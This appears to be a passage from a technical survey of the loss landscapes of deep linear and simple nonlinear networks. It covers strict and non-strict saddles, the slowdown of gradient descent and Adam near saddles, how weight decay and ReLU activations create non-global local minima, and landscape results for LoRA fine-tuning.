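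Linear networks do not satisfy the third condition, because the gradient of their loss is a polynomial that grows ever faster as the weights grow. Panageas and Piliouras relaxed the condition in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), requiring it only within a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. Their result also covers saddles that form continuous families, as those of linear networks do, but it assumes that gradient descent converges. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent converges for linear networks if the weights start in a bounded region and the steps, which may vary in size, are small enough. It also shows that only a set of starting weights with zero volume leads to a strict saddle.

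The result also holds for some variants of gradient descent. *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017) covers methods that update one block of weights at a time. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) covers, for almost every choice of the first trial step, methods that try a large step and shrink it until the loss falls enough. The result can fail for the remaining choices, since the paper gives a function and a trial step for which a large set of starting points jumps straight onto a strict saddle.

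None of these theorems bounds how long convergence takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), an overview of problems like those in the last section, explains that convergence with probability one need not be fast. In 2017, Du, Jin and colleagues constructed smooth functions with many strict saddles and proved that gradient descent on them, from an ordinary random start, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

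The delay builds up from one saddle to the next. Suppose that the weights escape each saddle along a different coordinate, and that this coordinate shrinks while the weights are near the earlier saddles. If it shrinks as fast as it later grows, it takes as long to grow back as it spent shrinking. The total time then roughly doubles at each saddle, so it grows about a million-fold over 20 saddles.

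Small random perturbations prevent this by keeping the coordinate from shrinking below the noise level. Pemantle showed in 1990 that noisy methods converge to local minima when all saddles are strict, and a 2015 result bounded the time this takes for gradient descent with added noise. In 2017 Jin and colleagues analysed a version that takes a small random step whenever the gradient is nearly zero. They showed that if the gradient and Hessian are Lipschitz, then with high probability the method reaches a point with a tiny gradient and almost no negative curvature in polynomial time. A non-strict saddle has zero gradient and no negative curvature, so the guarantee allows the method to stop there.

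### Which saddles are strict

Kawaguchi showed that non-strict saddles exist in networks with three or more matrices, but did not show how to recognise all of them. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz later gave a complete test for non-strict saddles of the squared loss, under the same conditions on the data as Kawaguchi's theorem.

The test looks at what happens when two matrices change together. They call a pair of positions (i, j) with i > j a pivot. Replace W_i by W_i + tU and W_j by W_j + tV. Each change on its own adds a non-negative amount to the loss at second order. The two together also add t² tr(UBVC), where

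B = W_{i−1} ... W_{j+1} and C = W_{j−1} ... W_1 Gᵀ W_L ... W_{i+1}.

Only this joint term can be negative, so a second-order descent direction requires both B and C to be nonzero.

The test itself uses XYᵀ instead of Gᵀ. Arrange W_L, ..., W_1 and XYᵀ in a circle and remove W_i and W_j. The matrices that remain form two arcs, and the products along them are the complementary blocks of the pivot:

- the inner block, W_{i−1} ... W_{j+1}, and
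- the outer block, W_{j−1} ... W_1 XYᵀ W_L ... W_{i+1}.

An arc with no matrices counts as an identity matrix. Let r be the rank of the product A. At a critical point, both blocks have rank at least r. A pivot is tightened if at least one block has rank exactly r, and a critical point is tightened if all its pivots are tightened.

The rank of the outer block equals r plus the rank of C. If it is r, then C = 0 and the joint term vanishes. If the inner block has rank r, the joint term can act only through the r directions that the network already uses. When A is the best product of rank r, the proof shows that the second-order change is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. If both blocks have rank above r, there is a spare direction on each arc. A suitable pair U and V, with one of them scaled by β, then changes the loss at second order by aβ² + cβ with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0, which is negative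 for small β of the right sign.

The full classification also uses r_max (the smallest width in the network, including the input and output) and the eigenvectors of Σ that the product keeps.

| Rank r of the product | Eigenvectors kept | Tightened? | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = r_max | the top r | either | global minimum |
| r = r_max | any others | either | strict saddle |
| r < r_max | not the top r | either | strict saddle |
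| r < r_max | the top r | no | strict saddle |
| r < r_max | the top r | yes | non-strict saddle |

At any critical point where the network keeps a smaller eigenvalue and omits a larger one, the tilt from 1989 still lowers the loss at second order. Non-strict saddles therefore occur only where A is the best product of its rank. In the running example with wide hidden layers, they can occur only at losses of 7, 2.5 and 0.5. The critical points with losses of 6.5, 5, 4.5 and 2 are strict saddles at any depth.

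A network with two matrices has only one pivot, (2, 1). Its blocks are an identity matrix and XYᵀ, neither of which has rank below r_max. Every saddle is therefore strict, as Kawaguchi had proved. With three or more matrices, a critical point is tightened whenever three of them have rank r. Removing two matrices from the circle always leaves at least one of those three in an arc, so the block formed by that arc has rank at most r.

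For the three-weight loss, with a = W_1, b = W_2 and c = W_3, the blocks are single numbers.

| Pivot | Inner block | Outer block |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | c |
| b and c | 1 | a |
| a and c | b | 1 |

A number has rank 0 if it is zero and rank 1 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0) the product has rank 0 and every row contains a zero, so the point is tightened and the saddle is non-strict. At (0, 0, c) with c ≠ 0, both blocks in the first row have rank 1, so the saddle is strict. This matches the eigenvalues of the Hessian there, which are c, −c and 0.

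In this example, the saddle at (0, 0, 0.01) is strict, but its negative eigenvalue is only −0.01, so a small displacement along the corresponding eigenvector takes about 100 time units to grow by a factor of 2.7. Strict saddles close to a non-strict one can delay training almost as long, so the classification alone doesn't determine the length of the delay.

### Adam near both kinds of saddle

Achour and colleagues compared the two kinds of saddle by training linear networks with five matrices, 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. The data were 100 pairs of inputs and targets, all independent Gaussian noise. They trained the networks with Adam at its default settings. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

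Every run started near a critical point whose matrices multiplied to the best rank-2 fit. In half of the 20,000 runs, the three middle matrices were identity matrices, which makes the saddle strict. In the other half, they had two ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all five matrices have rank 2 and the loss first falls at fifth order. Each matrix then received random noise of about 10% of its size. The escape epoch was the first pass through the data at which the loss was below the midpoint between its value at the saddle and its value at the best rank-3 fit.

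Adam left the strict saddles quickly but needed many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones. The paper shows the escape epochs in a histogram and gives no typical values. The long plateaus can look like convergence to a global minimum, so someone watching only the loss might stop training too early.

The comparison probably overstates the typical gap between strict and non-strict saddles. A middle matrix equal to the identity transmits every direction at full strength, whereas many strict saddles have much weaker curvature. The noise was also about 2.2 times larger in the middle matrices of the strict runs, because it was proportional to the size of each matrix. Neither point changes the conclusion that a non-strict saddle can delay an adaptive method even from a noticeable distance.

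Du and Hu proved that gradient descent from a standard random start reaches a global minimum in polynomial time if the hidden layers are wide enough, with a width at least proportional to the depth. Achour and colleagues point out that in this proof the product W_L ... W_2 keeps full rank throughout training. The pivot (L, 1) is therefore never tightened at a product of rank below r_max, so training never reaches a non-strict saddle.

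### Can training end at a non-strict saddle?

Under gradient flow, training always ends at a critical point. Wendin and Altafini give the argument for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. The weights stay bounded and the loss is a polynomial, so a theorem of Łojasiewicz implies that each trajectory converges to a single point. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, converges to the set of critical points with probability one when the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Neither result identifies which critical point training reaches.

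Gradient flow avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point. According to Achour and colleagues, earlier work by Bah, Rauhut and others leaves global minima and non-strict saddles as the only possible end points. The remaining question is whether the set of starting points that lead to non-strict saddles also has zero volume.

Gradient flow keeps every matrix W_iW_iᵀ − W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} constant. These matrices are all zero at the origin, so gradient flow can converge to the origin only from starting points where they are already zero, and the set of such points has zero volume. With three scalar weights a, b and c, these are the points where a² = b² = c². The argument fails at other non-strict saddles, where the conserved matrices can take many values.

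Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg developed a more general method, which magnifies the loss around the saddle. Let P be the first non-constant term in the expansion of the loss there, and let p be its restriction to the unit sphere. Close to the saddle, the direction from the saddle to the weights follows the gradient flow of p, and the distance between them shrinks only where p is positive or zero. A trajectory that converges to the saddle must therefore approach a critical point of p where p ≥ 0. They call the saddle weakly strict if p has a direction of negative curvature at every such point, and in that case almost every trajectory escapes the saddle.

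For the three-weight loss, P is −abc. Its critical points on the sphere with p ≥ 0 are the axis directions and the four diagonal directions where abc is negative. At each of these points, p decreases at second order in some direction, so the origin is weakly strict. More generally, the origin is weakly strict for any deep linear network unless XYᵀ = 0.

Their theorem that almost every trajectory avoids such saddles also requires the critical points of p to be isolated. This condition holds for the three-weight loss but not in general for networks with wider layers, where rotating a hidden layer turns one critical direction into a continuous family of others. They conjecture that the condition is unnecessary, but a proof of this would not bound the time training takes.

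### Learning one rank at a time

When the starting weights are small, the plateaus in Saxe and colleagues' learning curves lie near a series of saddles, and the rank of the product rises by one after each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. If every matrix in the running example starts at 0.01 times the identity, each diagonal entry again evolves separately under gradient flow. The table shows when each entry of the product reaches half its final value.

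| Target entry | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99 |

With three matrices, the loss stays near 7 until about time 33, near 2.5 until about 50 and near 0.5 until about 99. The drops between these levels are short, with the entries taking about 0.5, 0.8 and 2 time units to rise from a tenth to nine tenths of their final values. With two matrices, the rises take 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2 time units, about as long as the gaps between them, so the steps blur together. A much smaller initialization would separate them.

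This agrees with earlier theory. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien proved that a linear network with two weight matrices learns in steps as the starting weights shrink to zero. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely found in a simplified model that clear steps require exponentially small starting weights with two matrices, but only polynomially small ones with three or more.

At each plateau the product is close to the best fit of its rank, so stopping early gives a low-rank solution even though the loss has no term that favors one. Achour and colleagues noted that nobody had studied whether the saddles along the way are strict. For small initial weights, the conservation law suggests that they are non-strict in networks with three or more weight matrices. The conserved matrices are nearly zero, so all the weight matrices have nearly the same singular values. Near a saddle where the product has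 rank r, every weight matrix is then close to rank r, and saddles of this kind are non-strict at that depth.

Wendin and Altafini's survey contrasts this with training from larger weights, where the network learns all the singular values at once and converges faster. The survey also describes paths that connect the saddles. If the product moves in a straight line from diag(3, 0, 0) to diag(3, 2, 0), the loss falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5, and some choice of weights gives each product along the line. With three matrices, the second diagonal entry of each can be the cube root of the same entry in the product. The path leads out of the saddle even when the Hessian has no descent direction.

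Noise from stochastic gradient descent does not remove the steps. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) modelled this noise as a random force whose strength depends on the weights. If the singular vectors of the matrices line up and their sizes match, the model splits into a separate equation for each singular value, and the noise along each one peaks before the network has fully learned it. Experiments without these assumptions showed the same pattern.

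### Depth at width one

In the examples so far, training is slow because all the weights start small. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that very deep networks can also train slowly from standard initializations. The networks have width 1, so the product of the weights is a single number, w_1w_2 ... w_L. The proof requires the loss to be a fixed function of this product that increases above −½ and has its lowest values below −½. One example is (w_1 ... w_L + 1)², which is minimized when the product is −1.

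The main theorem covers weights drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, as in the widely used Xavier scheme. Gradient descent then needs a number of steps exponential in the depth L to come within a fixed distance of the lowest loss, with probability approaching one exponentially fast as L grows. This holds even if the step size grows exponentially with depth.

The average size of a Gaussian weight with variance 1 is below 0.8, so the average size of a product of 50 such weights is below 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. The derivative with respect to each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny. Shamir's main technical step was to show that these derivatives stay tiny everywhere within a fixed distance of the starting point.

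Among 50 random weights, the two smallest in magnitude are typically about 0.03 and 0.05. Setting both to zero gives a critical point, which is a strict saddle if no other weight is zero. The Hessian's negative eigenvalue there is proportional to the product of the other 48 weights, which is exponentially small. Training therefore starts close to a strict but nearly flat saddle, and a theorem about avoiding strict saddles gives no useful bound on the training time.

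Starting all the weights close to 1 does not help if the target is −1. The product must change sign, so the weights shrink together until their product is tiny, and training stalls until one of them crosses zero. Shamir proved an exponential lower bound for this case as well. He also proved that, for the squared loss, the time is not much worse than exponential if the starting weights differ enough in size.

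Shamir then trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices to approximate −I, with 50 runs for each depth and type of initialization. A run stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. In some of these settings, training time again appeared to grow exponentially with depth, and the result depended on how random the initialization was. The target is hard to reach from near the identity because the product's determinant starts near 1, while −I has determinant −1 in an odd dimension, so the product must pass through a matrix of lower rank. Shamir stresses that the results do not show that gradient methods cannot learn deep linear networks. Du and Hu's theorem covers wide networks, which these bounds do not.

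### Predictive coding

One way to escape flat saddles is to change the function that training minimises. Predictive coding, a training method inspired by theories of the brain, does this by treating the activity z_k of each hidden layer as a variable and minimising an energy, half the sum over all layers of the squared prediction errors ‖z_k − W_kz_{k−1}‖². For each example, it fixes the input and the target output, adjusts the hidden activities until the energy stops falling, and then updates the weights.

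Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, worked out the energy of a linear network once the activities have settled. For one example with output error e, it is ½eᵀS⁻¹e, where

S = I + Σ (W_L ... W_k)(W_L ... W_k)ᵀ,

and the sum runs over k from 2 to L. For the three-weight network this gives

(1 − abc)² / (2(1 + c² + b²c²)).

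At the origin, moving c alone to t lowers the energy from ½ to about ½ − ½t² but leaves the ordinary loss at ½. The Hessian of the energy therefore has an eigenvalue of −1 there, so the origin is a strict saddle of the energy. Once c has grown, a and b can grow exponentially too. If each weight starts at 0.01, gradient flow brings the product of the weights to 0.125 in roughly 10 time units on the energy, compared with 98 on the ordinary loss.

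Innocenti and colleagues proved that the origin is a strict saddle of the energy at any depth, and so is every critical point where both W_L and the product of the other matrices are zero. They conjecture that all saddles of the energy are strict. The conjecture holds at the point of the running example where all three matrices equal diag(∛3, 0, 0). Changing the second diagonal entry of W_3 from 0 to t lowers the energy from 2.5 to 0.5 + 2/(1 + t²), a second-order decrease, but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged.

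Their experiments support this. Starting from small random weights, predictive coding left the origin much faster than ordinary training with the same learning rate, in linear and nonlinear networks on standard image datasets. In another test, networks with four weight matrices and hidden layers of width 100 had to recover a rank-3 matrix from some of its entries. Ordinary training passed near saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2, and predictive coding escaped quickly when started near any of them.

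These comparisons count weight updates and leave out the work of settling the activities before each update. The theorems hold only when the activities have settled completely, which takes more iterations in deeper networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025), a doctoral thesis, still treats the claim about all saddles as a conjecture. It also shows that the problem of settling the activities becomes more ill-conditioned with depth, so some directions settle far more slowly than others. At least part of the difficulty therefore moves from training the weights to settling the activities.

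## Weight decay and nonlinear activations: where local minima return

Unlike the networks described so far, most networks in practical use are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and apply a nonlinear function between the matrices. Either change can create non-global local minima, which the plain linear network does not have. With weight decay, the small preparatory moves of the perturbation argument can increase the loss, and a nonlinear function may prevent those moves from reaching functions that fit better.

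### Weight decay on two weights and on three

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ is a positive number. With two weights the loss becomes

½(ab − 1)² + ½λ(a² + b²).

The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues λ − 1 and λ + 1, so the origin is still a strict saddle when λ < 1. The only other critical points are then a = b = ±√(1 − λ), and both are global minima. When λ ≥ 1, the origin is the only critical point and the global minimum. So with two weights, every local minimum is global for any λ.

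With three weights the loss is

½(abc − 1)² + ½λ(a² + b² + c²).

The first term has no second-order part at the origin, so the Hessian there is λ times the identity and the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. The loss there is ½, whereas setting all three weights to 1 gives a loss of 3λ/2, so the origin is not the global minimum when λ is below 1/3. The exact threshold is slightly higher, 2^(−4/3) or about 0.397, because weights somewhat below 1 give a lower loss.

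The argument fails with weight decay because its first move no longer preserves the loss. Without decay, we could move a and c to a small ε without changing the loss, which gave b a non-zero derivative, and then raise b to t to lower the loss by about ε²t. With decay, moving a and c adds λε² to the loss. The decrease exceeds this increase only if t is larger than λ, so the whole move cannot be made arbitrarily small.

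At distance r from the origin, |abc| is at most r³/(3√3), or about 0.19r³, so the loss exceeds ½ by at least ½λr² − 0.19r³. No point within about 2.6λ of the origin therefore has a lower loss than the origin. With two weights, the reduction in fitting error and the weight decay penalty are both of order r², and λ alone determines which is larger. With L weights, the reduction is of order rᴸ, so for L ≥ 3 the penalty is always larger close to the origin.

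Under gradient flow, three equal weights s now follow ds/dt = s(s − s⁴ − λ). With λ = 0.01, they converge to about 0.997 if they start above roughly 0.01 and shrink to zero if they start below it. Without decay, even weights that started at 0.009 would escape from zero after a long plateau.

### The penalty as a function of the product

Weight decay also changes the loss as a function of the product. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest possible sum of squares for L matrices with product A is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of A. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use this fact to replace the problem over the weights by a problem over A alone. For the two scalar losses, with p for the product, the new problems are to minimise

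- ½(p − 1)² + λ|p| with two weights, and
- ½(p − 1)² + (3λ/2)|p|^(2/3) with three.

At p = 0, the squared error falls with slope 1 as p increases. The penalty λ|p| rises with slope λ, so p = 0 is a local minimum only if λ is at least 1. The penalty λ|p|^(2/3) has infinite slope at zero, so with it p = 0 is a local minimum for every positive λ.

With two matrices, the penalty is convex and is the one used in the matrix LASSO. With three or more, it is not convex, and it is not differentiable at low-rank matrices, so the theorems for convex, differentiable losses do not apply.

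Kamber and Parhi prove that, for almost every target, all global minima of the penalised squared-error loss have the same product. The exceptions are targets for which two different products both minimise the loss. With three weights and target 1, for example, products of 0 and ½ both do so when λ is 2^(−4/3). They also show that, apart from these exceptions, all global minima of the scalar problem have the same Hessian eigenvalues. Without decay the eigenvalues can differ, because the eigenvalue a² + b² of the two-weight loss can be arbitrarily large along the curve ab = 1.

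### Every critical point of the regularised problem

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) classified all the critical points for the squared loss with identity inputs in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. Their result holds for any target Y, any layer widths and a separate decay strength λ_l for each matrix. The case of equal strengths shows the main ideas.

At a critical point the gradient with respect to W_k is now zero when

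P_kᵀGS_{k−1}ᵀ + λW_k = 0,

where, as before, S_{k−1} is the product of the matrices before W_k and P_k the product of those after it. Multiply this equation on the right by W_kᵀ, and multiply the corresponding equation for W_{k+1} on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ. Both then contain the same term P_kᵀGS_kᵀ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

W_kW_kᵀ = W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1}.

All the matrices therefore have the same non-zero singular values. The earlier saddle with W_1 = I, W_2 = diag(3, 0, 0) and W_3 = diag(1, 0, 0) is no longer critical, because its three matrices have different ranks. Chen and colleagues note that the earlier classification by tightened pivots also no longer applies, because it relied on changing the weights by arbitrary invertible matrices while keeping the product fixed. With decay, only rotations of the hidden layers still leave the loss unchanged.

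What remains is one scalar equation for each singular value y of the target that the network keeps. The shared singular value s that represents it must satisfy

ys^(L−1) = s^(2L−1) + λs.

Besides s = 0, this equation has two positive roots when λ is below a threshold, one at the threshold, and none above it. With three or more matrices, the type of a critical point depends on which singular values of the target it keeps and which roots it uses.

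| Singular values of Y kept | Roots used | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| the largest r | the larger root for each | local minimum |
| the largest r | a smaller root for at least one | strict saddle |
| any others | any | strict saddle |
| the largest r | a double root for at least one | non-strict saddle |

A local minimum is global if s is the best choice for every singular value of the target, including those for which the network uses s = 0.

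The 1989 tilt still works, which explains the third row. If the network keeps y_j but omits a larger y_i, we can rotate the singular vectors of W_1 and W_L from j towards i by an angle θ. Rotation preserves each matrix's norm, so the penalty stays the same, while the squared error falls by p(y_i − y_j) sin²θ, where p is the kept singular value of the product. The other kind of perturbation, which starts to use an idle hidden direction, no longer works because every matrix must gain a small entry t in that direction, which reduces the squared error by order t^L but increases the penalty by order t².

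In the running example with three 3 × 3 matrices and λ = 0.1, the critical points that keep the largest entries change as follows.

| Entries kept | Loss without decay | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Type with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | non-global local minimum |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.81 | non-global local minimum |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.04 | non-global local minimum |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | 0.69 | global minimum |

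Without decay, non-strict saddles could occur at exactly the loss levels 7, 2.5 and 0.5. The loss near those saddles was flat to second order in the idle directions, so even a small penalty turns these saddles into minima. Critical points that keep some other subset, such as the entry 2 alone, are still strict saddles.

Non-strict saddles now occur only at special decay strengths, where the two positive roots merge. In a simplified form, the condition of Chen and colleagues for a non-strict saddle is

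λ_1λ_2 ... λ_L = ((L − 2)/L)^(L−2) · (L/(2L − 2))^(2L−2) · y_i^(2L−2)

for some y_i among the d largest singular values of the target, where d is the smallest width in the network. If no y_i satisfies this equation, every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. If some y_i does, a non-strict saddle exists, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient. With three matrices and equal strengths the equation is λ ≈ 0.472y^(4/3), which gives 0.47, 1.19 and 2.04 for the running example.

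Gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a strict saddle, so for all other λ it almost always ends at a local minimum. Chen and colleagues add that, under a mild condition on the widths, it converges there at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. However, this minimum may not be global. In the running example, a start near zero leads to the minimum with loss 7. Weight decay thus replaces the saddles that caused the longest plateaus with points that training cannot leave. For two matrices, every critical point of the regularised loss is still a global minimum or a strict saddle.

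The experiments illustrate the theorem on a network with four weight matrices, 10 inputs, 20 outputs, hidden layers of width 5 and a decay strength of 10⁻⁴. The researchers used their formulas to construct a global minimum (loss 39.47), a non-global local minimum (59.31) and a strict saddle (289.07), and plotted the loss on a random two-dimensional slice through each point. The slices through the two minima were bowl-shaped, and the slice through the saddle rose in some directions and fell in others. Each slice covers only two of the 200 dimensions of parameter space, so it cannot prove that a point is a minimum. The experiments also did not measure how often training ends at a non-global minimum.

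### How a linear fit traps a ReLU network

Without weight decay, a nonlinear function between the matrices is enough to create non-global local minima. Yun and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer by an explicit construction. Their theorem for activations like the ReLU assumes that:

- the loss is the squared loss and the network has a single output,
- no linear function plus a constant fits the data exactly,
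- the inputs are all different,
- the activation multiplies positive numbers by one constant and negative numbers by a different one, and
- the hidden layer has at least two units.

The ReLU has constants 1 and 0. The network may also add a constant, called a bias, to the input of each hidden unit and to the output.

For inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 1, the best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, with loss 1/12. A ReLU network can fit the data exactly with max(0, x − 1), but it can also reproduce the straight line. It does so if its first hidden unit computes max(0, x/2 + 5/6), its second computes max(0, 1) and has an output weight of zero, and its output bias is −1. The input to each ReLU is then positive at all three data points, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

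The inputs to the hidden units stay positive after any small enough change to the weights, so the network still computes a straight line on the data. Since no straight line has a loss below 1/12, the point is a local minimum. Multiplying the first unit's weights by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number gives another local minimum, so there are infinitely many.

To show that these minima are not global, Yun and colleagues use two hidden units to bend the function between two neighbouring predictions. In the example, this raises the prediction at x = 0 by 1/8 and lowers the other two by 1/8, which reduces the loss to about 0.065. In general, they sort the data by straight-line prediction and split them into a lower and an upper group. If the errors in the lower group do not sum to zero, shifting the two groups slightly in opposite directions lowers the loss.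 A longer argument covers datasets where no split meets this condition.

Small weight changes can preserve the trapped network's loss, but they don't help it escape. Any nearby weights with the same loss give the same predictions at the data points. The derivative with respect to each weight is a sum over the data points of the error times an affine function of the input. At the best linear fit, all such sums are zero, so the gradient is zero at every nearby point with the same loss. Lowering the loss requires moving the bend of a hidden unit into the range of the data, which takes a weight change of at least a certain size.

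The theorem holds even for an activation with slopes 1 and 1 + ε, however small ε is. In the example, such a network can still fit the data exactly, but with output weights of about 1/(2ε), or about 50 for ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks, the local minimum keeps its loss of 1/12 while the better weights move to infinity. An almost linear network can therefore have a very different loss landscape from a linear one.

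Networks with smooth activations can also have local minima that aren't global. Yun and colleagues consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, trained on the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with targets 0, 0 and 1. The third input is halfway between the others, so the best linear fit predicts 1/3 for all three, with loss 1/3. For several common activations, including the sigmoid and tanh, some weights fit the data exactly, while others give the same predictions as the linear fit and form a local minimum. This single dataset doesn't show how common such minima are.

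### Local minima that gradient descent finds

The construction by Yun and colleagues needs hidden units that are active on every data point, and it doesn't show whether training ends at the local minima it constructs. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent to find out how often it gets stuck. Their target is a sum of k ReLU units, Σ max(0, v_iᵀx), where the vectors v_i are perpendicular and have length 1. The trained network is a sum of n such units with learned vectors, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is half the average squared error. When n = k, the global minimum is zero because the network can copy the target.

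They ran gradient descent 1,000 times from different random starts for every k up to 20 and every n from k to 20. When a run stopped at a point with a clearly positive loss, a computer checked that a local minimum was nearby. Let ε be the size of the gradient at the stopping point, m the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and B a bound on the third derivatives. At distance t, the loss exceeds its value at the stopping point by at least

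½mt² − εt − Bt³/6.

If m is positive and ε is tiny, this is positive everywhere on some small sphere around the point. Then the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. The program calculated the bounds with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion.

The smallest case with a non-global minimum was k = n = 6, where 3 of the 1,000 runs ended at one. The minimum lay within about 10⁻⁷ of the stopping point. The computer-assisted proof covers every k = n from 6 to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a non-global minimum.

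| Units in the target (k) | Network with k units | Network with k + 1 units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not run |

With two or more extra units, no run ended at a non-global minimum. But with one extra unit, the share of runs that did so rises steeply with k, so larger targets may need more than two. Safran and Shamir conjecture that enough extra units remove these minima altogether.

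At the minima for k = 6, five trained units each lie close to a different target unit and also have a component of about 0.31 along the remaining target unit. The sixth trained unit points away from that direction. All eigenvalues of the Hessian there are positive, the smallest being about 0.0047, so every small move raises the loss. In a linear network with two matrices, by contrast, we can always multiply one matrix by a constant and divide the other by it without changing the loss.

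These minima are still far better than a linear fit. Their average loss is about 0.025 for k = 6 and 0.033 for k = 20, compared with about 0.27 and 0.91 for the best linear function plus a constant. The target vectors don't have to be exactly perpendicular, since in high dimensions randomly drawn ones also lead to non-global minima with probability close to 1.

### ReLU units that fit half of a linear function

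In a ReLU network with a linear target, the straight-line trap disappears because the best linear fit is also the global minimum. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analysed the smallest such network,

v_1 max(0, w_1ᵀx) − v_2 max(0, w_2ᵀx),

with Gaussian inputs and target aᵀx. They trained both layers and considered positive v_1 and v_2. The network fits the target exactly when v_1w_1 = a and v_2w_2 = −a, so that one unit handles the inputs with aᵀx positive and the other those with aᵀx negative.

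All the other stationary points have v_1w_1 = (c + 1)a and v_2w_2 = ca, where c is any number above 0 or below −1. For c > 0, both units are active on the same half of the inputs, where their difference is (c + 1)aᵀx − caᵀx = aᵀx, the correct output. On the other half, both units are off and the network outputs zero. For c < −1, the two halves swap roles. The loss is ¼‖a‖² for every such c, so these points form continuous families of equal loss.

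These points are non-strict saddles, which is why they are difficult to escape. To find a descent direction, add the same small vector u, perpendicular to a, to both v_1w_1 and v_2w_2. Their difference is still a, so the network remains correct wherever both units are active. But the two units now switch on at slightly different boundaries, and between the boundaries only one of them is active. For ‖a‖ = 1, this changes the loss by about

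−‖u‖³ / (6πc²(c + 1)²).

With c = 1 and ‖u‖ = 0.1, the loss falls by only about 0.00001. A linear network needs at least three matrices to have a non-strict saddle, but here the ReLU creates one with two.

Tinaz and colleagues prove that gradient descent nevertheless avoids these saddles when it starts from small random weights with v_1 and v_2 positive and has a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. In the proof, w_1 first turns towards a and w_2 towards −a, then all the weights grow, and finally the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. This result cannot be proved from the loss landscape alone, because gradient descent from other starting points can end at the saddles. In one of their examples, it stalled at a saddle after starting with both units near 1.5a.

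In their experiments with two hidden units, training failed only when the two output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. If both are positive, the network cannot produce a negative output. The chance that all the output weights share a sign falls quickly as units are added, and training with more units usually succeeded. But non-global local minima can exist even when the target is linear plus a constant. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) classifies every critical point for such targets when the activation is cubic, and some are non-global local minima.

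### Low-rank adaptation

The perturbation argument applies more directly to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix fixed and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is small. The correction is a linear network with two matrices, even though the model around it is nonlinear.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) proves that every critical point without negative curvature is a global minimum if

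r/r* > (2δ/(1 − δ))².

Here r* is the rank of the target correction, and δ measures how unevenly the loss curves along low-rank directions, much like the isometry constant in matrix sensing. The condition requires δ < 1/3 when r = r*, and r > 4r* when δ = ½. For the same δ, the 2022 theorem on symmetric factorisation requires only a quarter of this rank. The LoRA theorem assumes that the loss curves upward along all these directions, which may not hold for a nonlinear model.

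If the loss is not convex, extra rank may not help. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) proves that for every rank of 2 or more and every positive regularisation strength λ, some smooth non-convex loss has a strict local minimum at BA = 0 that is not global. As in the two-weight example, the gain from a small correction and its regularisation penalty are both second order near zero. If the largest singular value of the loss gradient with respect to the correction is below λ, zero is a strict local minimum. If the loss is convex, no other point is then better, but a non-convex loss can fall steeply farther away.

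### What linear networks show about nonlinear ones

Researchers disagree about how far the linear results apply to training in practice. Yun and colleagues call the property that all local minima are global "rather brittle" and linear networks a special case. Their theorem supports this, since an arbitrarily small change to the activation can destroy the property. Sun and colleagues consider the linear results early but not strong evidence for nonlinear networks. They object that the linear theorem does not explain the benefit of width, and Safran and Shamir's experiments strengthen this objection, since no run failed with two extra units.

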